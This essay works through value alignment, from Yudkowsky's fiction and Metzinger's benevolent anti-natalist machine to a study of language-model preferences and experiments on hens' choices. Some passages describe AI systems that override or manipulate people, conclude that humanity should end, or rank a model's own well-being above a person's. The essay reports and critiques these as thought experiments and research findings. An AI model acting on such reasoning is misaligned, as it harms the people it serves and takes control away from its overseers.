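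Some values should evolve more easily than others. Yudkowsky has guessed that an intelligent species that evolved elsewhere would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, since learning from reward and punishment is a simple solution for evolution to find. He thought such a species was moderately likely to dislike monotony and unlikely to have a sense of humour. The Superhappies fit this guess, since they know a great deal about pleasure but have never told a joke.

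In *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, six days before the first ending, he argues that leaving out one value could ruin everything. A future that did not inherit human values in reliable detail would, he claims, contain "almost nothing of worth". For example, a powerful mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something, and so give people the feeling of having friends without giving them any friends.

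Whether one omission does this much damage depends on how values combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind has 100 units of effort to spend on pleasure, friendship and novelty, and that each yields the square root of the effort spent on it. Dividing the effort evenly yields about 5.8 from each. If total worth is the sum, this mind reaches 17.3, while a mind that leaves out novelty and puts 50 units into each of the other two reaches 14.1, about four-fifths as much. If total worth is the product, the first mind reaches about 192 and the second reaches zero. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because friendship and boredom seem to work more like factors in a product. It is harder to believe this of every human value, since a world that had lost only the enjoyment of sad music would be worse but far from worthless.

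Yudkowsky's own novella is a difficult case for the stronger claim. In the first ending, people lose pain and heartbreak but keep their art and their love, and some readers wanted them to accept. He could reply that this future turns out as well as it does because the Superhappies negotiated over human values instead of leaving them out. The argument also assumes that one mind shapes the whole future according to its list of values. If people could still see what was happening and object, they would probably do so if the same day kept repeating.

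### What Yudkowsky thinks an enjoyable life needs

In the weeks before the novella, Yudkowsky published a series of essays called Fun Theory, about what would make life enjoyable if people had the technology to arrange it as they liked. *Complex Novelty* discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind and carves table legs by the thousand. The character is content, but Yudkowsky doesn't want to become him. He thinks that a good life needs new things to learn, and that more intelligent minds can find more of them, just as people can enjoy many things a chimpanzee cannot.

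*High Challenge* compares life with a video game. A game that players could win by pressing one button would give them victory but no fun, and Yudkowsky concludes that people should want to remove tedious work but keep difficulty. People value how they reach a result, as well as the result itself and how it feels.

The Superhappies could accommodate the first of these claims fairly easily, since they have already offered to enjoy more complex pleasures. The second would be harder for them, because people can fail at a challenge, and failing usually hurts. They might design challenges that people didn't mind failing, but someone who didn't mind failing might not care much about succeeding either.

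Yudkowsky is less certain about pain than the second ending might suggest. In *Serious Stories* he worries that a life in which nothing went wrong might have the same flaw as a novel in which nothing goes wrong. But he thinks pleasure would probably keep its meaning without pain for contrast. He also observes that severe pain is much easier to produce than equally intense pleasure. He leans towards removing only the pointless and destructive pain, but says he doesn't know whether that arrangement could last.

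These claims come mostly from one thoughtful person asking himself what he would want, which is reasonable evidence about human values. But a Superhappy could accept them all as a description of human beings and still see everything they describe as a flaw to repair.

### Whether better reasoners would agree

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, the three species in the novella might be disagreeing about facts, in which case at least two of them are wrong about something. Better reasoners should make fewer mistakes, so minds of very different origins might converge on the same values as their reasoning improved.

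*Superintelligence 9* reproduces a version of this argument by the philosopher John Danaher. Some true beliefs may necessarily motivate whoever holds them. If moral beliefs are among these, and a more intelligent mind acquires more true beliefs, then a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn what is right and want to do it, so it could not keep just any final goal.

The argument conflicts with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Bostrom makes three replies that don't rely on Hume. A mind's final goals might outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be extremely good at getting what it wants without acquiring the relevant moral beliefs. And engineers might build a mind with nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Danaher expects a firm realist to reject the first reply and say that true moral beliefs would always outweigh other goals.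 He takes the second more seriously, because a paperclip maker has no obvious need to find out whether pain is bad. He concludes that, because so much is unsettled and at risk, people should act for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

Hume and those who expect knowledge to change desires disagree only about whether learning more could change what someone wants for its own sake. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay for general readers, presents Hume as holding that learning about the world shouldn't change what one wants. It contrasts him with Immanuel Kant, whose followers, according to the essay, expect the desires of rational beings to converge. A commenter objected that someone who wants to drink what they think is gin stops wanting to when they learn it is gasoline. Hume can accept this, because the person wanted the drink for the sake of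 something else.

In the novella, the Babyeaters send the humans a long, carefully composed argument for eating their own children. They argue that producing many offspring and eating most of them speeds up evolution, and that this should convince anyone because evolution and survival matter everywhere. A human officer asks whether they have tried having thousands of children instead of hundreds to speed it up further. They could, but they haven't. They were eating their children millions of years before they had heard of evolution, so speeding it up is not their real reason. The humans recognise that their own arguments against eating children would do no better. The Confessor tells Akon that when the aliens ask what they "should" do, they are asking a different question from the one humans ask with that word.

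A realist would reject the Confessor's claim, and could point out that humans also disagree about what they should do. In the novella's future, people have legalised non-consensual sex. The Confessor was born centuries earlier and belonged to a group that nearly tried to overthrow the government over it. If "right" refers to whatever humans value, it is unclear which century's humans it refers to. A realist can say that one side was mistaken.

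But realism may not support people who want to keep their pain. Someone who believes that better reasoners have better values should take seriously the possibility that the Superhappies are right, since they reason faster and know more than humans do. Convergence might also have worse results. In one scenario in the Oxford essay, superintelligences discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. A machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside. Even a widely shared concern for suffering could lead to conclusions most people reject. Thomas Metzinger, for example, imagines a benevolent machine that concludes people should not exist.

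Language models give another reason to expect agreement, one that doesn't require moral facts. A paperclip maker might develop with no contact with human thought, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. It can explain why someone might be ashamed of a kindness, or miss a difficult father. It therefore starts much closer to people than a species with a different biology and history would.

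A mind can understand a value without holding it. A confidence trickster, for example, needs to understand trust very well. The Superhappies talk to the humans through software that translates culture as well as language, and it goes from version 2 to version 16 during the story. The Lady 3rd becomes warmer and easier to talk to with each version, but she is using version 16 when she proposes that people start eating infants.

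Human writing also contains principles that people might not want a more powerful mind to apply consistently. Many people justify how they treat animals by pointing to human intelligence or the richness of human lives. A system that applied this reasoning could conclude that people should give way to minds as far above them as they are above squirrels. It would have learned the principle from people, who could not easily show that it had misunderstood.

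### Measuring what language models prefer

Researchers can at least ask current models which outcomes they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made language models choose between two possible outcomes at a time, including gaining money, saving lives and changes to the model's own situation. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would count as indifference.

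They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. They gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistency, and predicted that the model would choose x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. If the averages are one point apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. The more capable the model, the better this scale fitted its choices. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

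Few people would defend some of the preferences. The researchers inferred from the choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI intended either result.

The researchers calculated the ten-to-one figure from a fitted curve on which value grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. They did not ask the model how many Americans one Japanese person is worth. Suppose that saving ten times as many people adds 1.15 points to an outcome's value, and that the model rates saving one Japanese person 1.15 points above saving one American. The exchange rate is then ten to one. If saving ten times as many people added 4.6 points instead, the same gap between nationalities would give a rate of about 1.8 to one. A modest bias can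 therefore produce a striking exchange rate if the model gives too little weight to the number of lives. People often neglect numbers in much the same way when they decide how much to give to charity.

A forced choice may also create some of the preference it measures. Someone who has to say which of two strangers to save will name one, even if they would much rather say that both matter equally. Answers can also depend on wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave models the kind of questions social scientists use to compare cultures, and found that the results shifted with the format of the questions. The regularities that Mazeika and colleagues found are too strong to be pure noise, but they don't show that a model would act on the same preferences when doing real work.

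Even on a cautious reading, the study counts against the hope that learning from human writing is enough to give a model values that people would endorse. Models also go through further training, partly on people's approval of their answers, which can introduce other distortions. Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct a model's preferences by training it to match the choices of a citizens' assembly, whose members were simulated by a language model. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that were not in the training.

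## Metzinger's benevolent machine that concludes people should not exist

A machine could start from values that people endorse and still reach a conclusion that most of them would fight. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) describes a superintelligence that people have built and now accept as an authority on both facts and moral reasoning. It advises them on politics and social policy. It also studies them closely, works out what they care about most, and concludes that it would be best if there were no more of them. This is a form of anti-natalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is bad or wrong.

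The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine is benevolent. It fully respects people's interests and the values they gave it, including the high value they place on happiness.
2. It understands human psychology better than people do, including the ways in which evolution has led them to deceive themselves.
3. It finds that conscious creatures suffer, and fail to get what they want, much more often than they notice. Hardly any of them has a life in which the good even equals the bad.
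4. It finds that people implicitly rank the prevention of suffering above the creation of happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. People reject the conclusion because of "existence bias", a drive to go on living that evolution gave them whether or not living is good for them.

The machine concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger does not say what it then does. He notes that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and do not want to kill anyone. He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, to show that a superior moral reasoner could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism out of compassion. He says it is not a prediction and gives it no probability. He expects that people would immediately declare war on such a machine. In an edited German version, *Die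 mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he adds that the machine would know this in advance.

The Superhappies in Yudkowsky's novella wanted to abolish human pain because of their own values, whereas Metzinger's machine claims only to have worked out what people value. This is like a superintelligence telling the couple in the jealousy example that being singled out isn't worth 50 pleasant days to them, whatever they believe. People can be wrong about what they value. A man who says his family comes first may learn something from a diary full of working weekends, but the diary doesn't show whether he values work more than he thought or values his family and keeps letting them down.

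### Whether most lives contain more suffering than joy

Metzinger concedes that the empirical premise might be false. He adds that people might be able to make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the superintelligence's help, a possibility he calls "Scenario 2". This is a serious alternative to extinction, because a machine that could repair people's lives would need a reason to end them instead. He points out that wild animals would still suffer even if every human became a vegan Buddha. But human extinction alone would not help those animals either, and it would remove the only species that might one day try to help them.

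In an earlier chapter, *Suffering* (2016), he describes two small pilot studies with philosophy students in Mainz. For a week, a server sent each student ten text messages a day at random times. At each message, the student decided whether they would choose to relive the moment just before it in an eternal afterlife made up of moments from their life. On average they chose 11.8 moments a week, or almost 31%. In the second study, he asked instead whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, and the figure was a little over 28%.

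Metzinger says that these results cannot count as significant and that advanced philosophy students are not a representative sample. The two figures for the first study also imply that the students rated only about 38 of the 70 moments, and nobody knows what the others were like. More seriously, a moment can be not worth reliving without being bad, such as waiting for a lift. Suppose that 31 moments in 100 are good, 55 are neutral, and 14 are as bad as the good ones are good. A student would decline to relive 69 of them, even though the good moments would outnumber the bad by more than two to one.

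A superintelligence could collect far better data on how people feel. People misjudge their own feelings, especially when they forecast them, and frequent reports of how they feel at the moment could correct a rosy memory of the past year. But the machine is supposed to find more suffering than people could ever discover themselves, so it would probably have to overrule some of those reports too. It would then need a measure of suffering that does not depend on what people say they feel. Yet it would first have to compare a pattern of brain activity with people's reports to find out whether that pattern was suffering.

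### Whether people care more about suffering than happiness

The machine's case for ranking suffering first starts from how suffering feels. Suffering comes with an urgent need for something to change, and often with a sense of losing control or of the self disintegrating, so it is more than the opposite of happiness. Metzinger thinks that people dimly recognise this when they judge it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. Most people would agree with that judgement, but it falls well short of showing that people should not exist, since a parent can comfort a crying child before attending to a contented one without wishing that neither had been born.

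Psychologists have tested how much extra weight people give to suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of extreme feelings. One group imagined that some people always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest always felt as if someone were torturing them. The other group imagined that everyone felt each way for part of the time. On average, participants in both groups thought that about 75% of the people, or of the time, would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers ran another study with mild feelings, which they told participants were exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%.

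If people consider a world neither good nor bad overall when a share h of its population is happy, they count each unhappy person h / (1 − h) times as much as each happy one. A share of 75% gives a weight of 3, and 61% gives about 1.6. A machine that accurately worked out these participants' values would therefore count suffering somewhat more than happiness, but enough happiness could still outweigh it. In a further study, Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. Participants thought adding a very happy person was about as good as adding a very unhappy one was bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* interprets the results as a "weak asymmetry" and derives from them a priority on avoiding futures with large numbers of miserable beings, a much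 more modest aim than ending humanity.

With weights like these, the machine's conclusion depends heavily on how people feel. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and reports that the total for humanity turns negative. Such a calculation has to assume a point on the scale at which a life is neither good nor bad, and the ratings alone do not determine where that point is. Suppose that six people rate their lives 7, four rate theirs 4, and points below neutral count one and a half times. The total is 12 − 6 = 6 if neutral is 5, but 6 − 12 = −6 if neutral is 6.

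The survey answers may not be stable either. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the result about adding people because he expects answers to change with the populations participants can choose from. A commenter in *The psychology of population ethics* thinks the answers look inconsistent, since participants weigh suffering more heavily than happiness but approve of creating neutral lives.

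The machine might claim that these answers rest on a commitment people had not noticed. Philosophers sometimes do this. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) sets out an argument from principles that seem plausible to the conclusion that some depth of suffering is so bad that no amount of well-being could make up for it. Someone who accepts the principles could treat this as a discovery about their own values. They could also decide that one of the principles must be wrong, because they find the conclusion harder to believe. The argument shows only that they can't consistently keep all the principles and reject the conclusion.

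### What could make the machine's ranking correct

A moral realist would say that one of these responses fits the moral facts, but that may not comfort anyone. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) cites a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that everyone should maximise pleasure minus pain, is objectively true. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are a poor use of matter by that standard, so everyone would die, and the machine would be right about something that people had got wrong.

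Metzinger's machine can't be right by discovering moral facts, because he denies that there are any. "Normative sentences have no truth-values," he writes. The machine tries to find out what is in people's own interest by looking for the best way to make their moral intuitions consistent.

There is usually more than one way to make a person's conflicting beliefs consistent. Consider a woman who believes that preventing suffering always comes first, that her own life has been worth the suffering in it, and that it would be sad if humanity came to an end. The machine shows her that these beliefs conflict. She could keep the first and conclude that her life was a mistake. Or she could decide that suffering counts for more than happiness but doesn't always come first, and keep the other two. Either change would make her beliefs consistent. The obvious way to choose between them is to ask which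 she would accept after hearing all the arguments, but Metzinger supposes that most people would never accept the machine's conclusion. The machine therefore has to claim that they would accept it if existence bias didn't distort their judgement.

### Explaining disagreement as bias

Metzinger introduced the term "existence bias" in *Suffering* for people's tendency to do almost anything to prolong their own existence and, when uncertain, to choose survival by default, even against reason. He distinguishes this from status-quo bias, the tendency to favour the way things already are.

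Metzinger's scenario includes a good argument that people's desire to live is weak evidence that their lives are good. Evolution would have produced creatures that wanted to live whether or not their lives were good, because those that didn't want to live left fewer descendants. But this doesn't show that people's lives are bad. Judging that still requires examining the lives themselves.

The same reasoning applies to the machine's evidence, because evolution also explains why pain feels so urgent. An animal that ignores a predator may die, while one that ignores a ripe fruit only misses a meal. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it seems also to discredit the feeling that suffering matters more than joy. Metzinger might reply that the badness of pain is part of the experience, wherever the experience came from, but people who enjoy their lives could say the same about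 the goodness of joy.

Whether a charge of bias is fair depends on how someone could check it. Suppose a wine critic gives expensive bottles higher marks, but the difference disappears when a researcher covers the labels. The researcher could have found that the labels made no difference, and the critic can see her mistake in the results. A superintelligence could test for existence bias in a similar way. If the bias inflates people's view of their lives, people who have lost their fear of death should rate the same kinds of experience lower than others do. If they don't, the machine should withdraw the charge.

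Metzinger's account of his students is less careful. Their low scores surprised them, and many offered explanations. One said that most moments are neutral. Others said that what counts is the high points, longer stretches of life, or a contribution to knowledge. He suggests that these were "cognitive confabulations", stories they invented to make their results look less bad. Perhaps they were, but the point about neutral moments is a sound objection to the measurement even if the student raised it only to feel better.

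Near the end of the essay, Metzinger asks what would happen if the machine told people that they could never be truly rational, because evolution had shaped them not to see their own faults. The machine could then dismiss any objection they raised. But if the claim were true, people also could not trust the judgement that led them to accept the machine as a moral authority. A machine that had misunderstood human values could make the same claim, so the claim would not help people find out whether their machine had understood those values.

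### Whether wanting to live is a mistake

Wanting to live is a bias only if it departs from some standard, and it may be part of the standard. On a desire theory of welfare, a person's good consists in getting what they want, so someone who wants to go on living is not making a claim about their good that might be false. A hedonist can more easily call this desire a mistake, since a person may want to continue a life that contains far more pain than pleasure.

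Both descriptions fit some people. A man in constant agony may hold on only because death terrifies him, and he might be glad to lose the terror even if he then chose to die. A woman with a painful illness may want to live because she is halfway through a book and her daughter is nine. The machine could dismiss her reasons as a story produced by her survival drive. Even if the drive explains why she looks for reasons, she still cares about her daughter, and a longer life would give them more time together. Philosophers raise a similar worry about ideal advisers, who might know so much that they would think the actual person better off dead.

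Metzinger observes that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, because no bias would stop it. This may make it a more impartial judge of human life, but it may also mean that the machine has never wanted anything the way people want to live, and so lacks evidence available to people.

### How views of extinction differ

Nobody suffers from not existing, but someone killed instantly in their sleep doesn't suffer either, and most people think that killing them would be terrible. If the machine spares the living because they want to live, it gives weight to a wish even when nobody would feel the loss. It then needs a reason to disregard their wish to have children or for humanity to continue.

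Philosophers who study extinction disagree about what would be bad about it beyond the dying. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Émile Torres (2025) separates the process of Going Extinct from the later state of Being Extinct. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. On "equivalence views", nothing else about extinction is bad. On "further-loss views", the state is also bad because of everything that would never happen. "Pro-extinctionists" think the state would be better than humanity's continued existence, though most of them oppose any violent way of reaching it.

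Torres considers a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years, and notes that this resembles Metzinger's scenario. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks that supporters of that view would presumably have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was forced. But the machine in this example has a "superpower" of social manipulation, so people who stopped having children might not know whether it had reasoned with them or manipulated them. The last generation might also suffer a great deal. The anti-natalist philosopher David Benatar accepts that their misery might justify creating some new people to phase humanity out gradually.

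People who hold further-loss views would object even to a voluntary and painless human extinction. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children. Others would regret the loss of art and science, or of the chance to finish what earlier generations began. Torres also quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who sees a close connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. If he is right, people who hope songs and friendships will still exist in a thousand years are showing how much they value them, and the machine would have to explain why that hope is a bias.

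Pro-extinctionists would welcome voluntary extinction. Benatar's reason is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out. The machine's conclusion depends on either an asymmetry like this or its claim that nearly all lives are bad on balance. The fact that nobody suffers from not existing shows at most that Being Extinct would not be bad for anyone, but the machine claims that it would be better.

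### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor is more sympathetic to Metzinger's argument than most critics would be. *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing suffering. In it, Gloor says there are many reasons to think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and he finds merit in the idea of existence bias. His first objection is that the machine considers only how people feel and leaves out their life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

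Gloor's main objection concerns how anyone would build the machine. To give it the goal of helping with ethics, its designers would have to say exactly what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", but they may not have a precise idea, and different people may mean different things. Teaching the machine from examples would not avoid this problem, because someone has to choose and label the examples. The designers would also have to decide which preferences it should learn. If it inferred them from people's behaviour, it would never conclude that people were biased, since whatever they did would count as what they wanted. If it worked out what better informed and more consistent versions of people would want, it would have to resolve conflicts within each person, which Gloor thinks could be done in many ways. He concludes that people would need to make a good deal of philosophical progress, and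 some hard judgement calls, before such a machine could help them.

Those judgement calls affect how people should treat the machine's verdict. The scenario is possible only if the designers' instructions allowed the machine to settle on a view that nearly everyone rejects. Gloor thinks people might accept this if the machine could eventually persuade them by argument, without trickery. If it could not, they would have to choose between trusting the way they had set it up and trusting their own sense of which outcomes are unacceptable. Someone who chose the latter could say that the machine had only developed its creators' opinion about what humans should value, and had never discovered what they do value.

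Gloor does not think that people should simply trust their present moral views, since they have had blind spots before and probably have some now. But if nothing fixes the direction of moral progress, an inquiry with no limits could end in "progress" unconnected with anything people now mean by ethics. He takes Metzinger to be asking whether people would allow the machine to reach a conclusion like this one, or would rule it out in advance by treating the wish to go on existing as beyond question. Gloor leaves the question open. A middle course would be to let the machine argue for extinction but not act on it. People could then take time to consider its reasons, though if the machine were right, the suffering would continue in the meantime.

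Gloor would rather people worked together to build an AI that helped everyone understand their own goals and then found a compromise. It should aim for a future with the broadest possible support and comparatively little suffering, and the plans should include safeguards against disaster. Universal anti-natalism would almost certainly not win that support, but Metzinger's Scenario 2 might if its details were attractive enough. Gloor would allow some suffering. If some people's idea of a good future includes rock climbing, with its aching muscles and moments of fear, he thinks those who care most about suffering should let them have it. Giving the prevention of suffering absolute priority would rule this out, but giving it only the extra weight that Caviola's participants did probably would not.

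## Hens choosing cage floors: a test of judging another kind of mind

Metzinger's machine judges creatures less capable than itself. People do the same whenever they decide how to keep farm animals, and researchers have tested some of those decisions by letting the animals choose.

In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* attacked the keeping of laying hens in crowded battery cages. The animal welfare scientist Duncan recounts that the public outrage led the British government to set up a committee under Professor Rogers Brambell. In its 1965 report, the committee criticised, among other things, the "chicken wire" on which some caged hens stood. It thought a hen's foot was badly suited to gripping this thin netting with hexagonal holes, and recommended a heavy rectangular mesh instead.

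According to *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997), this recommendation prompted the first experiment that used animals' choices to settle a question about farm animal welfare. Hughes and Black published it in 1973. They kept hens in cages with two sections, each with a different floor, and recorded how long the birds spent on either side. They compared four floors, two at a time. The hens were mostly indifferent, but they preferred the fine hexagonal netting to a coarse rectangular mesh and to perforated steel. Photographs from underneath suggested that this was because the thin netting supported the foot at more points than the thick mesh did.

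The mistake was small, since the hens hardly minded either way, and the committee had not claimed to be certain. Replying to the report in the British Parliament, the agriculture minister noted that the committee had based its standards on its own judgement, without supporting scientific findings, and believed they might soon need revision (Hansard, 1966). The government therefore declined to impose most of the detailed housing standards by law.

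Experts have made worse mistakes about animals. Some vets claimed that restraint distressed sheep less if a pulsed, low-voltage current immobilised them during procedures such as shearing. Fraser and Matthews describe how Rushen tested this by training sheep to walk along a runway to a pen, where he restrained some with the current and some without. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became harder to move along the runway than the others. The vets may have assumed that the sheep were calm because they weren't moving.

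### How to ask a hen

The idea of asking animals came from W. H. Thorpe, an animal behaviour researcher on the Brambell Committee. In an appendix to the report, he described African buffalo that were captured in Kenya, kept in pens, and released in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they came back and tried to get into the paddocks. Thorpe thought people could "ask" these buffalo which life they preferred because, unlike most farm animals, they had lived both ways.

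A preference test offers an animal two or more options and measures which it enters or how long it stays. Such tests assume that animals choose in their own best interests, according to *Evaluating enrichment approach 2*, a guide from NC3Rs, a British organisation concerned with laboratory animals. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the biologist Marian Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a larger pen, and was surprised to find no preference between them. She also tested hens in a T-shaped maze, where one turn led to five minutes in a cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run, and they clearly preferred the run.

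An animal's choices in a preference test depend on how the test is set up. Pigs like straw for foraging but don't much care about it when they are at a feeder. They choose to lie on it when cold and avoid it when warm. One experiment found that sows about to give birth preferred narrow stalls, but another found that they strongly preferred wide ones. Fraser and Matthews suggest that the narrow stalls in the first experiment may have appealed because they gave more cover, or because the sows could walk straight through them. So a single result, such as the one about cage floors, deserves less confidence than several results from different set-ups.

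A preference may also be too weak to matter much. Researchers test its strength by making the animal give something up. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (Dawkins, 1978), hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass floors to wire. When they had to choose between a small cage with grass and a larger one with wire, they chose the small cage with grass. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens would enter cages in which they could hardly turn round if the floor had litter, loose material that they can scratch and bathe in.

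These experiments show a limitation of the original floor test. Hughes and Black's hens could choose only among four hard floors, with no grass on offer, so their choice of the fine netting showed at most that it was the least bad of the four. A preference test can correct how people rank the options they have thought of, but people still have to think of the options to test.

In *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, Lagadic and Faure (1987) found instead that hens gave litter a low priority compared with more space. To enlarge the cage, their hens had to peck a key that moved a motorised barrier. Fraser and Matthews doubt that this is a fair test, since hens naturally peck to get food and walk to get somewhere new. But it isn't obvious why making hens get space in an unnatural way would make space look more important than litter.

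Food is a more familiar standard of comparison. In her 1977 study, Dawkins compared hens' preference for the outdoor run with their preference for food and for the company of other hens. In a later study, she made hens that had gone without food for 0, 3 or 12 hours choose between a cage with food and a cage with litter. Their wish to bathe in the litter was about as strong as their wish to eat after three hours without food.

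Dawkins also borrowed elasticity of demand from economics. Demand for something is inelastic if people go on buying nearly as much of it when the price rises, as they do with necessities. With animals, researchers can raise the amount of work needed instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pig gets 40 portions of food a day by pressing a panel 10 times for each, which makes 400 presses. If each portion then takes 20 presses and the pig still gets 38 portions, it makes 760 presses, so the food must matter a good deal. If it gets only 20 portions, it is working no harder than before. The researchers Matthews and Ladewig tried this with real pigs. When they raised the number of presses needed for food from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more and got a fairly constant amount. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not press enough to make up for the increase.

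Measurements like these show how much an animal wants one thing compared with another but, as Dawkins herself pointed out, not whether it suffers without the thing it wants more. A hen with nothing to bathe in might be miserable, or she might be only mildly uncomfortable, like a person whose lunch is an hour late.

### Preferences that depend on what a hen has known

Dawkins reports that hens clearly preferred the outdoor run, although those that came from cages tended to choose the cage at first. A few minutes in the run were enough to change this. Hens that had been living outside chose the run very consistently from the start. If she had tested only caged hens, and only once, she could have concluded that hens like cages.

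Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to someone's circumstances adaptive preferences. They make it hard to learn about welfare from choices, because a creature that has known only poor conditions may choose them. The adjustment can take much longer to undo than it did with the run. In one experiment, sows that were used to concrete strongly preferred it to metal and plastic floors, and this preference weakened only after several weeks. They may have needed that long to become confident at walking and lying down on the other floors. Some preferences might take longer to change than any experiment lasts.

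The outdoor hens had habits too, so habit is not a reason to dismiss only the caged hens' choices. A better reason to trust the preference for the run is that caged hens came to prefer it after trying it, while outdoor hens that spent time in the cage kept choosing the run. Hens that had tried the run could also go back to the cage if they disliked it, whereas the couple in the jealousy example could not easily go back.

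Researchers can also look for signs of a need that don't depend on what the animal chooses. In *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, Nicol (2023) describes experiments in which she kept hens in small spaces for one or two months. When she released them, they stretched and flapped their wings far more than usual. Other behaviour, such as aggression, did not increase in the same way, so she infers that the wish to stretch had kept growing while the hens could not act on it. Even a hen that chose a cage out of habit might have this need.

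Besides preferring what is familiar, animals may choose badly because they don't foresee the consequences. Some farmers used trap-nests, which lock a hen in after she enters to lay. She may then wait several hours without food, water or company until someone lets her out. Hens keep using these nests, but that doesn't show that they think the nest is worth the wait, because they may not connect entering with being stuck later. Hens can take some account of the future. Nicol and her colleagues found that they would wait six seconds for 22 seconds of access to food rather than two seconds for three seconds of access, but this doesn't show that they can weigh up a wait of several hours.

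Fish swim away from water polluted with copper but generally do not avoid phenol, even at lethal levels, presumably because they cannot detect it. A person who knows about phenol should overrule the fish. As with the antifungal for Conitzer's ants, the person can check this judgement by seeing which fish survive. Researchers need some other check for floors and cages, because all the animals survive.

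### Checking choices against other signs

Nicol thinks that only a hen can ultimately tell people what matters to her, so a hen's preferences can serve as a "gold standard" for other measures of welfare. One reason to trust these preferences is that hens choose consistently. When Nicol and her colleagues repeatedly offered hens the same two environments, a hen usually picked her favourite at least five times out of six. Hens that preferred environment A to B and B to C also chose A over C more often than expected by chance. This shows that they weren't choosing at random, but a hen with a fixed habit would be consistent too.

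Better evidence comes from other signs of how the hens were doing. In earlier studies, Nicol and her colleagues found that hens in environments they preferred were calmer when handled, preened more, shook their heads less, had drier droppings and showed less physiological stress. The hens' preferences matched these signs, although the two might easily have disagreed.

*Assessing animal welfare*, by Paul, Browne and colleagues including Nicol, compared more measures over a longer time. The researchers dropped the assumption that any single measure was the true one. They put half of their 60 hens in pens with features that most hens like, including deep wood shavings, a dustbath and occasional treats such as spaghetti. The other half had wire floors, four hours of white noise a day and unpleasant surprises such as recordings of barking dogs. At the end, the researchers also tested each hen's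 preference by letting her choose seven times between a pen like hers and one of intermediate quality.

The researchers taught 24 of the hens a task meant to reveal their mood. A hen got a mealworm for pecking an orange circle of one colour strength on a screen, and a puff of air for pecking one of another strength. The researchers then showed her circles of strengths in between. A hen that pecked at these was acting as if she expected the mealworm, which they took as a sign of optimism and therefore of a better mood. This difference between hens is called judgement bias.

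After six weeks, hens that preferred their own pens were more optimistic than hens that did not, but after 24 weeks the difference had gone. The hens may have got used to their surroundings, or learned that the in-between circles never brought a mealworm. With 24 birds, it is also quite possible that the first result was a fluke. The timing is odd in any case. The researchers tested individual preferences only at the end of the study, so one would expect those preferences to match the hens' mood at 24 weeks better than their mood four months earlier.

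The test of individual preference was also rather crude, since it sorted hens by which pen they chose more often. A hen that had no preference would still have ended up in one of the groups. If she chose at random, she would have split her seven choices four to three about 55% of the time.

Some of the other signs agreed better. Hens in pens that most hens like foraged more on the ground and had lower pulse rates during handling, and so did hens that preferred their own pens. Hens that preferred their own pens also had lower blood sugar, whichever kind of pen it was, which suggests less stress. A hen that has come to like a barren pen may therefore really be less stressed in it, so her preference may be more than a mistake. But hens in the pens that most hens like had stronger leg bones, so a contented hen in a barren pen might still have weak bones.

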